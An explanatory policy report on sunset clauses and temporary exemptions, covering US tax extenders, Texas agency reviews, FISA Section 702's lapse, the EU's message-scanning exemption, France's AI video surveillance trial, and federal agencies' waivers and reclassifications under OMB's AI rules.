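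Scholars disagree about whether requiring a second vote does any good. The law professor Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that end dates suit new and poorly understood risks, because lawmakers can act early and decide again when they know more. Rebecca Kysar, who studies tax law, argued against them in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), because a tax break that is always about to expire gives its beneficiaries a reason to keep paying lobbyists and gives politicians repeated chances to ask those beneficiaries for support. The two arguments are compatible. The value of a sunset clause depends on whether anyone gathers evidence before the deadline and whether the legislature uses it.

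### The research tax credit

In 1981 Congress created a tax credit for companies that increased their research spending, hoping to reverse a decline that had begun in the late 1960s. The credit was due to end in December 1985, but it was extended 16 times and became permanent in December 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit* (2022). It was temporary for 34 years, and the extensions lasted about two years on average.

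The credit also lapsed several times. It expired in June 1992 because President George H. W. Bush, for reasons unrelated to the credit, vetoed two bills that would have extended it. Congress revived it in August 1993 and backdated the revival to cover the gap. Congress also backdated the extensions that followed lapses in 1997 and 1999. But when the credit lapsed in June 1995, Congress restored it only from July 1996, so companies received no credit for the year in between.

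Backdating an extension weakens a sunset clause, because a company that expects the revival can plan as if the research credit had never lapsed. Companies that did not expect it had no incentive during the gap, and later collected the credit for research they had decided to do anyway. Congress passed the 2014 extension near the end of that year, and it covered only 2014.

Congress kept the terms short more because of budget rules than because it planned to review the credit. In the early 1990s it had to count the cost of a long extension over ten years and offset it with tax increases or spending cuts. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, explains that lawmakers can find the money for a temporary extension more easily than for a permanent one. Congress therefore never had to defend the cost of a 34-year tax break.

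Some of the renewals improved the research credit. It originally applied to spending above a company's average for the previous three years, so spending more in one year made the credit harder to earn in the next three. Critics pointed this out, and Congress changed the formula in 1989. But Congress cut the rate from 25% to 20% in 1986 as part of a wider tax reform, without analysing how well the credit had worked.

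Keeping the research tax credit was defensible. Studies indicated that from the 1980s to the early 1990s, each dollar of the credit stimulated about a dollar of extra research. That finding would have supported making the credit permanent long before Congress did so in 2015. In 2022, the Congressional Research Service reported that it was still widely agreed that the credit could work better, so Congress had made it permanent without fixing it first.

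### Other expiring tax breaks

The research credit was the best known of the "tax extenders", temporary tax breaks that Congress regularly renews together. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions that Expired in 2014 (“Tax Extenders”)* lists 52 that expired that year. In December 2015 a single law extended all of them, some permanently and the rest for a few years. Since Congress dropped none, it probably did not judge each provision on its merits.

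The Tax Policy Center's *The Perpetual, Immortal, Eternal, Never-Ending Tax Extenders* supports Kysar's point about lobbying. It reports that Congress had extended eight times since 1996 a credit for employers who hire disadvantaged workers, and that such a history means "client fees in your pocket" for a lobbyist.

The record in 2025 was more mixed. Accounting Today's *Tax Strategy* reported that in July Congress made most of the individual tax cuts of 2017 permanent, months before they were due to expire. Other provisions lapsed at the end of the year. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions That Expired in 2025* (2026) lists the hiring credit, faster write-offs for motor-racing tracks, tax incentives for poor areas, and larger health-insurance subsidies that Congress first adopted in 2021. Members of Congress had already introduced bills to extend and enlarge the hiring credit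 and to make the racetrack provision permanent.

Lawmakers have regularly let tax breaks expire for a year or longer before reviving them retroactively, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Expired Tax Breaks Spur Corporate Push for Retroactive Fixes* (2026). Malara (2025), in *Staffing Firms*, advised employment agencies not to panic about the hiring credit, because failure to renew a program "does not mean the program is going away".

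The smaller provisions may be harder to renew this time. The accounting firm KPMG (2025) judged that none of them was as politically compelling as the research credit, which used to drive Congress's year-end tax bills. If that is right, making the credit permanent left the smaller provisions without a bill likely to include them. Their earlier renewals would then have owed more to being in the same bills as the credit than to their own merits.

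### State agencies

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976 and Texas followed in 1977, after scandals had damaged confidence in government. Another 34 states have since adopted some form of sunset process, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?*. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in a 1990 survey that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took a great deal of legislators' and staff time and seldom ended an agency.

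Texas kept its sunset law and set up the Sunset Advisory Commission to carry it out. Before an agency's end date, the commission's staff evaluate the agency, and the commission takes public comments and makes recommendations. The legislature then considers a bill to continue the agency, typically for another 12 years. If no bill passes, the law abolishes the agency, which may continue business for up to one year, according to the commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). The process currently covers 134 agencies.

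The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports that since 1977 Texas has abolished 42 agencies and programs outright. It has abolished another 54 but transferred or merged their functions. Outright abolitions have averaged less than one a year, which is low for a process with abolition as its default. But abolition is a poor measure of success, because a state needs someone to license doctors even if the licensing board is badly run, and legislators can reform the board in the bill that continues it. The commission says its reviews have led to major improvements in almost every area of state government, although it is judging its own work.

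The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, objects that these reforms are not always the ones the reviewers wanted. Because the legislature has to pass a bill to keep an agency from being abolished, interest groups try to add their own measures to it. The foundation argues that the process has recently helped these groups enlarge government rather than make it more efficient, and wants the state to repeal the provisions that make the bills "must pass".

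Officials can also get around the deadline. In 2019 the Texas legislature failed to pass a bill to continue the state's plumbing board. Governor Greg Abbott kept the board open until 2021 by executive order, relying on emergency powers tied to Hurricane Harvey, which had struck two years earlier.

Even so, the Texas process has an advantage over the tax extenders. Staff whose job is to evaluate agencies review each one before the legislature votes on it, so lawmakers have findings to debate. Congress could renew 52 tax breaks without a comparable review.

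### Section 702

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires the US government to get a court order for each person it wants to monitor, and to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, added in 2008, works as an exemption from that rule. A special court approves general procedures for up to a year at a time, and intelligence agencies choose the targets, who must be foreigners believed to be abroad. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community. They also collect messages between those targets and Americans, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search for the Americans' messages without a warrant.

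Congress gave Section 702 an end date from the start and extended it seven times.

| Date of law | Section 702 to expire |
|---|---|
| July 2008 | December 2012 |
| December 2012 | December 2017 |
| December 2017 | January 2018 |
| January 2018 | December 2023 |
| December 2023 | April 2024 |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 |
| 17 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 |
| 30 April 2026 | 12 June 2026 |

Four of the seven extensions lasted less than four months and only gave Congress more time to argue. In April 2026 Republican leaders in the House failed to pass a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one, and settled for a ten-day one (Michigan Public, 2026). The House approved the next extension, of six weeks, by 261 votes to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). On 11 June it rejected another, and Section 702 expired the following night. EPIC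 (2026), a privacy group, blamed Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the lapse as probably the first meaningful one in the law's history, since the Senate had missed its midnight deadline only briefly in 2024.

Surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that under the 2008 law, orders already in force continue until their own expiry dates. The court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March 2026, a month before Section 702 was due to expire, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the power formally ended. A transition period is reasonable, because the agencies would otherwise have to drop every target overnight or apply for hundreds of thousands of individual orders. But it also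 means Congress could miss its deadline without any immediate effect on intelligence.

Six days before the lapse, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, looked for a way to continue without a vote. They wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, urging that the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, "if necessary", to authorize surveillance that would fill the gap.

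By November, supporters in both parties wanted to restore Section 702 before the new Congress took over in January. One plan was to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who wants a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In a letter, 27 groups opposed using the defence bill this way (Demand Progress, 2026, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*). As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include Section 702.

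The deadline has clearly given critics of Section 702 bargaining power they would not have under a permanent law. It may also have restrained the FBI, whose searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The April 2024 renewal wrote the FBI's approval procedures for these searches into law, but the FBI already had those procedures, so the sunset clause can't explain the whole decline. Attaching a renewal to the defence bill would remove much of the deadline's benefit, because members could not reject the surveillance power without rejecting the whole bill.

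### The health department's expiring regulations

In January 2021, on the last full day of Donald Trump's first term, the US Department of Health and Human Services published a rule that would have made most of its regulations expire unless it assessed each one, generally within ten years of issuing it. Regulations that were already old would have had five years. Any regulation with a significant effect on many small businesses would also have needed a fuller review. A 1980 law already required agencies to review such regulations periodically, and the department admitted that it had often failed to do so. It argued that officials would carry out the reviews if the regulations would otherwise expire.

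Local governments and health groups sued. The Biden administration postponed the rule before it took effect and withdrew it in May 2022. The department concluded that it had underestimated the work, which would have taken staff away from other duties. It also concluded that regulations could expire because nobody had reviewed them in time. Hospitals, drug makers and patients would have had to plan without knowing which regulations would survive.

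The department was right that agencies neglect old regulations, but its solution was risky. If an agency misses a review, a sunset clause on a safety regulation removes the safeguard, while a sunset clause on an exemption normally restores it. An agency with too few reviewers would therefore usually do less harm by putting end dates on its exemptions than on its rules.

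## European exceptions for message scanning and algorithmic video surveillance

In April 2026 a European Union exemption that let companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse expired after the European Parliament refused to extend it. By the end of July the exemption was back in force, although more members of Parliament had voted to stop it than to allow it. France also let an experiment with AI video surveillance expire in March 2025 and later revived it. Both measures ended on schedule, but legislators could still restore them.

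### Why messaging services needed an exemption

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. Until December 2020 it did not cover messaging apps or web-based email, and some providers scanned users' messages for abuse material under the EU's general data protection law. A new definition of "electronic communications service" then brought these companies under the directive, as the preamble to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains. Providers that scanned messages now needed an exemption to continue.

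In July 2021, the EU adopted a temporary exemption that lets providers scan messages for child sexual abuse material but does not oblige them to. To find known images, software computes a digital signature, or "hash", for each picture and compares it with those of confirmed abuse material. Providers can also use AI to look for new images and for signs that an adult is grooming a child. As compensating measures, the current version requires them to use the least intrusive technology available, consult a data protection authority, give users a way to complain and delete data within 12 months. A person must confirm any suspected grooming or new image before the provider reports it.

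The exemption was meant to last until the EU had a permanent law. It was due to end on 3 August 2024, or sooner if that law replaced it, according to EPRS (2023), the European Parliament's research service. The Commission proposed the permanent law in May 2022, and Parliament was ready to negotiate in November 2023. The law had still not been agreed when the EU extended the exemption to 3 April 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively approves extension of temporary measures* (2024) reports. The Council, which represents the national governments, did not agree on its negotiating position until November 2025.

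### The lapse in April 2026

The Commission proposed a second extension, to April 2028, on 19 December 2025. That left less than four months to pass it. The digital rights network EDRi points out in *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026) that EU legislation usually takes at least a year, and suspects that the Commission wanted to leave no time for amendments.

On 11 March, Parliament voted 458 to 103 for a shorter, more limited extension, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves Commission’s proposal to extend ePrivacy Directive derogation*. Parliament's version would have ended in August 2027, covered less material and required a judge's approval. The Council wanted the Commission's text unchanged, and the talks collapsed five days later. On 26 March, Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions,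 according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). Most members had supported some kind of extension two weeks earlier, so the exemption lapsed because the two institutions could not agree on its terms.

A child-protection coalition of 247 organisations warned in Eurochild's *This is sadly no April Fool’s joke* (2026) that reports of abuse would "drop dramatically", police would lose leads and children would remain in abusive situations. The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, also expressed grave concern, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

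When the directive first began to cover messaging services in December 2020, reports concerning the EU fell by about 58%, according to *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house that receives most such reports. But that drop may be a poor guide to 2026, because this time Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would "continue to take voluntary action" on their messaging services. Meta reported about 1.5 million abusive items concerning EU users in 2024, while the four other companies that reported to the Commission found about 12,000 items and cases between them. If Meta did keep scanning, most of the detection probably continued.

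The companies took a legal risk by continuing to scan. Tar (2026) reported in *Platforms face EU legal 'gray zone' to continue scanning* that lawyers saw a greater chance of court challenges. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, says in *EU Failure on Child Safety* that EU law does not explicitly prohibit scanning without the exemption but leaves its legality uncertain. Smaller companies with less money for lawyers may have been more cautious. The lapse removed the legal protection for scanning but did not necessarily end the practice. American surveillance under Section 702 also continued past its deadline, but under valid court orders.

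### How 314 votes failed to stop the revival

Parliament's rejection in March ended only the first stage of the EU's legislative procedure. On 2 July the Council adopted its own position, which would restore the exemption until April 2028, and sent it to Parliament for a second reading. EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) blames Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, for suggesting this to the national governments. The procedure was lawful but rarely used after a rejection, and many people had thought the proposal was dead.

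In March, opponents needed only more votes than supporters, but the July vote was a second reading, where they needed a majority of all members, including those who were absent or abstained, to stop the Council's text from going through. European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) puts the threshold at 360. Some press reports, including Stan's *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill* (2026), gave 361, which is the majority for a full chamber of 720. Only 719 members held seats that week, judging by the attendance figures in HowTheyVote.eu's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*.

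The table shows the main votes. The amendment figures come from EDRi and from CADE's *European Parliament moves to exclude encrypted chats from voluntary message scanning*.

| Date (2026) | Proposal | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Extend the exemption to April 2028 | 228 | 311 | Failed |
| 9 July | Reject the Council's text | 314 | 276 | Failed, 46 votes short |
| 9 July | Scan only specific suspects | 322 | 255 | Failed, 38 short |
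| 9 July | No scanning for new images | 345 | 237 | Failed, 15 short |
| 9 July | No scanning for grooming | 346 | 254 | Failed, 14 short |
| 9 July | Exclude encrypted messages (two amendments) | 369 and 362 | – | Passed |
| 9 July | Reject the text as amended | 276 | 286 | Failed |

The exemption ended in March with 311 votes against it, but it returned in July despite 314 votes against it. Abstaining or not voting in July had the same effect as voting for the Council's text, and 17 members abstained and 112 did not vote. The timing also hurt the opponents because, according to EDRi, many members usually miss the last session before the summer break. The vote was held in that session because the centre-right European People's Party had won a vote, 331 to 304, to use an urgent procedure, which also bypassed the responsible committee.

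The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* confirms that in the last vote in the table, once the text excluded encrypted messages, opponents no longer had even a simple majority for rejecting it. A majority of those voting therefore accepted a narrower exemption, or at least preferred it to none. But Parliament reached that vote only because the first attempt at rejection had failed. Under the March rule, that first vote of 314 to 276 would have rejected the text.

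The rule applies to all EU legislation at this stage, and there is a reasonable case for it, since a bill should not go back and forth indefinitely. But it is awkward for temporary exemptions. This one had lapsed and the ordinary privacy rule was back in force, yet the people who wanted to keep that rule needed the larger majority.

The Council approved the amended text by written procedure on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The text excludes any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied", which also rules out scanning a message on the user's phone before the app encrypts it. France complained that this exclusion was "very broad", but agreed to the text so that reports of abuse could resume. The new exemption took effect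 on 31 July 2026 and runs until 3 April 2028.

### What the evaluations could not establish

EDRi objects to scanning everyone's messages, rather than only those of people reasonably suspected of a crime, as a disproportionate breach of privacy however good the cause. Germany's data protection authorities took a similar position on the permanent law in Datenschutzkonferenz's *DSK appelliert an die Gesetzgebungsorgane der Europäischen Union* (2026), which urged legislators to give up untargeted mass surveillance permanently. The Internet Watch Foundation replies that scanning is not surveillance, because software makes the comparison and nobody sees a message unless the software flags it.

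Whether the intrusion is proportionate depends partly on how many children the scanning protects and how many innocent people it flags. The exemption requires companies and governments to report figures on both. The European Commission's second review of those figures, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (November 2025), found that thousands of children had been identified over the reporting period and millions of images and videos removed from circulation. It said voluntary reporting contributed significantly to protecting children, but called the data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on proportionality.

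Many governments sent their figures late, and some sent only part of them or none. Companies did not use the standard reporting form, which they said had arrived too late. They also did not tell the Commission whether they had used the least intrusive technology or consulted the data protection authorities, though the exemption required both. The Commission nevertheless concluded that there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate", which is a weak finding when so much of the relevant evidence is missing.

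The error rates are hard to compare for the same reason. In 2024, human reviewers at Google rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its software had matched to known abuse material, or 0.5%. Meta reported a rate of 0.12%, but it counted only decisions it had reversed, so that figure would leave out mistakes that no user challenged. Yubo, a social app for young people, reported that its moderators took no action in 13% of the cases its software had flagged as grooming. The users in those cases were probably not reported to the police, but a moderator might still have read their private messages.

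These figures help explain why Parliament wanted to limit scanning to known images. The best argument against that limit is that it would miss images no one has identified yet. The Internet Watch Foundation adds that offenders can now generate abuse images with AI, and these will not match anything in a database. Parliament's limit would reduce false alarms but leave some abused children undiscovered.

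The evaluations had little visible effect on renewal. The Commission's first review, in December 2023, had found similar gaps in the data, and the EU extended the exemption four months later. Only three weeks after the second review, the Commission proposed another two-year extension. The next review is due at the end of January 2028, 18 months after the new exemption took effect and about two months before it expires. To avoid another rushed extension, the Commission will have to propose any renewal before it finishes that review.

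A permanent law would remove the need for a temporary exemption. Negotiators have provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of it, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. As of 1 December 2026, they still disagreed about the same questions as in March. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted to limit searches to known images and specific users, with approval in advance. The next round of talks was scheduled for 8 December. The governments' version would largely make the exemption permanent, while Parliament's would end most of the scanning that the exemption allows.

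Whether the current exemption is temporary or permanent matters because its preamble acknowledges that limits on privacy interfere with the confidentiality of communications if they "permanently" involve indiscriminate monitoring of all users. By April 2028 the exemption will have been in force for more than six years, under three separate decisions that each treated it as temporary.

### France's video surveillance experiment

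In May 2023 France passed a law for the 2024 Paris Olympics that allowed the authorities to test AI analysis of camera and drone footage. They could use the software at sports and cultural events that faced a serious security threat, to look for signs of danger such as abandoned objects, fires, weapons or crowd surges. The law did not allow the software to use facial recognition. It required an evaluation of the experiment and set it to end on 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games.

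The evaluation committee, chaired by Christian Vigouroux, found that the software was fairly good at spotting people who entered a closed area or moved against the permitted direction. It was much less reliable at detecting abandoned objects and fires, and how well it judged crowds depended heavily on the place and the position of the cameras. These results gave little support for making the system permanent. They were consistent with extending the trial, since the software might improve, but that argument could justify an extension after almost any disappointing result.

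Before the committee reported, officials had already begun to ask for more time. Laurent Nuñez, then the head of the Paris police, said in September 2024 that he favoured continuing the experiment. Parliament added an extension to a bill on security in public transport. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck out the extension because it had too little connection with the original bill. The Council did not rule on whether the surveillance was justified, so Parliament could still try again with a more suitable bill.

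Parliament did so in the law for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, which extended the experiment to the end of 2027. This solved the procedural problem, but the new end date was still more than two years before the Games the law was written for. A bill in 2026 then sought to extend the experiment to 2030. Another Olympics gave the government a new reason to use the software, but did not improve the software's ability to detect abandoned bags.

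## Extensions and waivers under the US government's own AI rules

American federal agencies had until December 2024 to put safeguards on their riskiest AI systems or stop using them. The Office of Management and Budget, which wrote the rule, extended the deadline by up to a year for 206 uses of AI and ruled out any renewal. Before that year was over, a new administration replaced the rule and moved the deadline to April 2026. Agencies granted few formal waivers when the new deadline came. Some instead decided that a system was not high-risk or moved it back to an earlier stage of development, and either step meant the safeguards no longer applied.

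### The two memos

In March 2024, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) set out the original rule, known as M-24-10, for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. The agency then had to monitor the system, train its operators and keep people in charge of significant decisions. If the system affected rights, the agency also had to check for discrimination, notify people of decisions against them, and let them appeal or opt out.

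President Trump's budget director replaced this memo with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI", and required seven safeguards:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment, including a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system
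- monitoring for harm once the system is in use
- training for operators
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate

The rules no longer required agencies to notify people of adverse decisions or to let them opt out. They apply only to the agencies' own use of AI (private companies get waivers under other laws), and the safeguards do not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems.

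A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on things such as someone's rights, health or access to a job. Suppose software flags a benefit claim as suspicious and a clerk stops the payment. If the clerk stopped it because of the flag, the output was plainly a principal basis for the decision. If the clerk investigated first and stopped it because of what the investigation found, the agency can argue that the output was not a principal basis, even though nobody would have looked at the claim without the flag.

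### What a waiver requires

Under M-25-21, a chief AI officer can waive one or more safeguards for a specific AI application or component, but cannot exempt all of a department's systems at once. The officer must make the decision in writing and base it on a risk assessment of that system in the setting where the agency uses it. The assessment must support one of the two grounds described earlier, greater overall risk or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations.

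The chief AI officer must coordinate with other relevant officials but may not delegate the decision, so a project manager who is behind schedule cannot sign a waiver. However, the officer must also promote the use of AI in the agency, so waiver decisions are less independent than in the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, where a separate office had to agree.

The officer must certify each year that every waiver is still valid. The officer must also reassess a waiver if the system or its use changes significantly, and can revoke it at any time. The officer must send OMB the scope, justification and evidence within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows. If the agency keeps the use itself secret, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) still requires it to publish the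 number of uses with waivers and the number of requirements waived for each.

These terms are demanding, but they include no end date. M-25-21 sets no consequence for failing to certify a waiver, so a forgotten waiver would presumably continue. The officer does not have to require any compensating measure, and OMB receives a report of the waiver but does not have to approve it.

### Pilots and reclassification

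M-25-21 exempts pilot programmes "of limited scale and duration" from all seven safeguards, but sets no maximum length for a pilot. The agency's chief AI officer must certify each pilot, and the agency must keep a central record of these certifications. People who interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

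An agency can also reclassify a use as not high-impact. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for certain purposes, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. The list is broad, so agencies need a way to show that a particular use does not meet the definition. Under M-24-10, this was as demanding as a waiver. Only the chief AI officer could make the finding, based on a risk assessment, and the officer had to report it to OMB within 30 days and certify it every year. M-25-21 kept most of those conditions for waivers but dropped them for reclassification.

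| Under M-25-21 | Waiver | Finding that a use is not high-impact | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief AI officer | "An appropriate agency official" | Chief AI officer |
| Safeguards removed | Only those named | All seven | All seven, except where practicable |
| Risk assessment | Required | Advised | Not required |
| Report to OMB | Within 30 days | On request | Not required |
| Scheduled review | Yearly | None | None |

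An official whose system has no appeal process could ask the chief AI officer to waive the requirement to have one. The official could instead send the officer a written finding that the system's output is not a principal basis for any decision, which would remove that requirement and the other six. The officer can overrule the finding at any time but does not have to review it. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each finding, but OMB's reporting instructions for 2025 set out a procedure only for waivers.

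### The extensions of December 2024

M-24-10 let agencies ask OMB to extend the compliance deadline for a particular AI use by up to a year. Requests were due by 15 October 2024, according to OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024). Each request had to explain why the agency could not comply in time, what it was doing to reduce the risk in the meantime, and how it would meet the full requirements.

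The government's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) reported extensions for 206 of the 227 uses that agencies had by then listed as affecting rights or safety, or about nine in ten. In *AI in Action* (2025), the federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana, nevertheless wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases".

The proportion of listed uses with extensions, 206 of 227, makes the agencies look less prepared than they were. The *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* listed 351 uses by 23 January 2025, after more agencies had reported. If none of the additional uses had an extension, the share was 59%. Many safeguards were also already in place. Martorana reported that by mid-December agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the listed uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Yet these were two of the three safeguards for which agencies most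 often wanted more time, along with the duty to mitigate newly discovered risks. At most 45 of the 227 uses lacked an impact assessment, and at most 68 lacked an independent evaluation. Many of the 206 extensions must therefore have been for other safeguards, or for work that agencies finished soon after applying.

FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) noted that the Department of Veterans Affairs had 145 of the 227 uses. If all the extensions were for those 227 uses, at least 124 were for Veterans Affairs. The department runs hospitals, and OMB considered whether refusing an extension would interrupt critical services. Switching off dozens of medical tools because their paperwork was incomplete could have harmed patients.

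OMB had ruled out renewals, so the last of these extensions should have ended by 1 December 2025. OMB did not renew them, but in April 2025 M-25-21 rescinded the old memo and gave agencies 365 days to comply with the new one. The new deadline was 3 April 2026, four months later than any extension could have lasted. Agencies did not have to request the additional time, justify it or reduce the risk in the meantime, and the new deadline also applied to uses that had never had an extension.

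Agencies needed some time to adapt to the new administration's rules, but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that M-25-21 had largely retained the earlier safeguards. By the new deadline, agencies had therefore been working on them for two years, which Anex-Ries called "a pretty decent runway".

### What agencies did in April 2026

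FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. The answers and updated agency inventories it describes in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* showed very few waivers. One was for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Department of Energy's chief AI officer had waived the tool's independent review, even though the department had classified it as not high-impact. If that classification was right, the tool did not need a waiver.

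Reclassification was more noticeable. The Department of Energy changed Oak Ridge National Laboratory's uses of Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 from high-impact to not high-impact. The EPA did the same for an AI system that manages records. The EPA's one remaining deployed high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements, and the agency said it was confirming the status of its systems.

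Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to the pre-deployment stage or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update and did not respond to FedScoop. A budget dispute had partly shut down Homeland Security for more than 50 days, but the department had known about the deadline for a year.

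Most of these changes could have innocent explanations. Copilot is a general office assistant, and an agency that first listed it as high-impact may have been cautious. A deadline also gives officials a reason to recheck labels chosen in a hurry. Veterans Affairs may have done what OMB wanted, because M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using noncompliant systems, and a system in pre-deployment should not be in use. The inventory entry alone doesn't show whether employees stopped using the system. The Department of Energy did not answer FedScoop's questions, so its reasons are unknown.

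Across the government, agencies do not appear to have reclassified systems wholesale. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 175, or 85%, were still high-impact a year later and 32 were not. Eight uses that had not been flagged in 2024 had become high-impact. The 32 included nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, among them software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to prioritize. Excessive caution in 2024 is a less plausible explanation for reclassifying that software than for reclassifying an office assistant.

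In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. M-24-10 had used the same phrase, but Brookings notes that agencies in 2024 had to give details of uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, a broader test. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* says that agencies across the government reported 445 high-impact uses in 2025 and another 110 that they had presumed to be high-impact but determined were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the phrase might be confusing some officials and giving others a loophole. Friedler thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process at all.

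A high-impact label also did not guarantee that the safeguards were in place. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies first published those inventories in January, before the deadline, so many of the gaps may have been allowed at the time.

### Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several changes for which the department gave no reason. Customs and Border Protection reclassified its mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact and deleted the safeguard information it had previously published. Tom Bowman of CDT called this possibly "the most troubling entry in the set". The agency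 might have had a good reason to reclassify the tool, but it had no obvious reason to remove evidence of work it had already done.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to the pilot stage, though the department said the tool had been in operation since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which read "in-progress". The pilot exemption would apply if ICE had reduced the tool to a small, short trial. If only the label changed, a system that had missed the deadline was still in use without the safeguards.

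Other changes brought more protection. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, although it said an appeal process was "not applicable". Homeland Security explained in writing why it had downgraded a visa database. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", used since 2019 to rate how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond, but did not say whether the new rules were the reason.

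In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security adopted a directive that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including prohibitions such as the one on improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. Bowman objected in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) that the officer could lift this prohibition with no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and "no expiration date". A waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so the officer would still have to report any waiver of OMB's seven safeguards. But OMB's M-25-21 has no equivalent ban on large-scale monitoring, and its reporting duties probably would not cover a waiver of the department's ban.

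### The hiring memo of August 2026

Screening job applicants is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses. On 27 August 2026, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that many such uses would generally not qualify as high-impact. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) lists among these exclusions AI that summarizes résumés, checks whether applicants meet the minimum qualifications, or looks for missing documents before a job offer. Even software that scores and ranks candidates can fall outside the definition if an official can trace each score to the applicant's answers and the agency's scoring plan.

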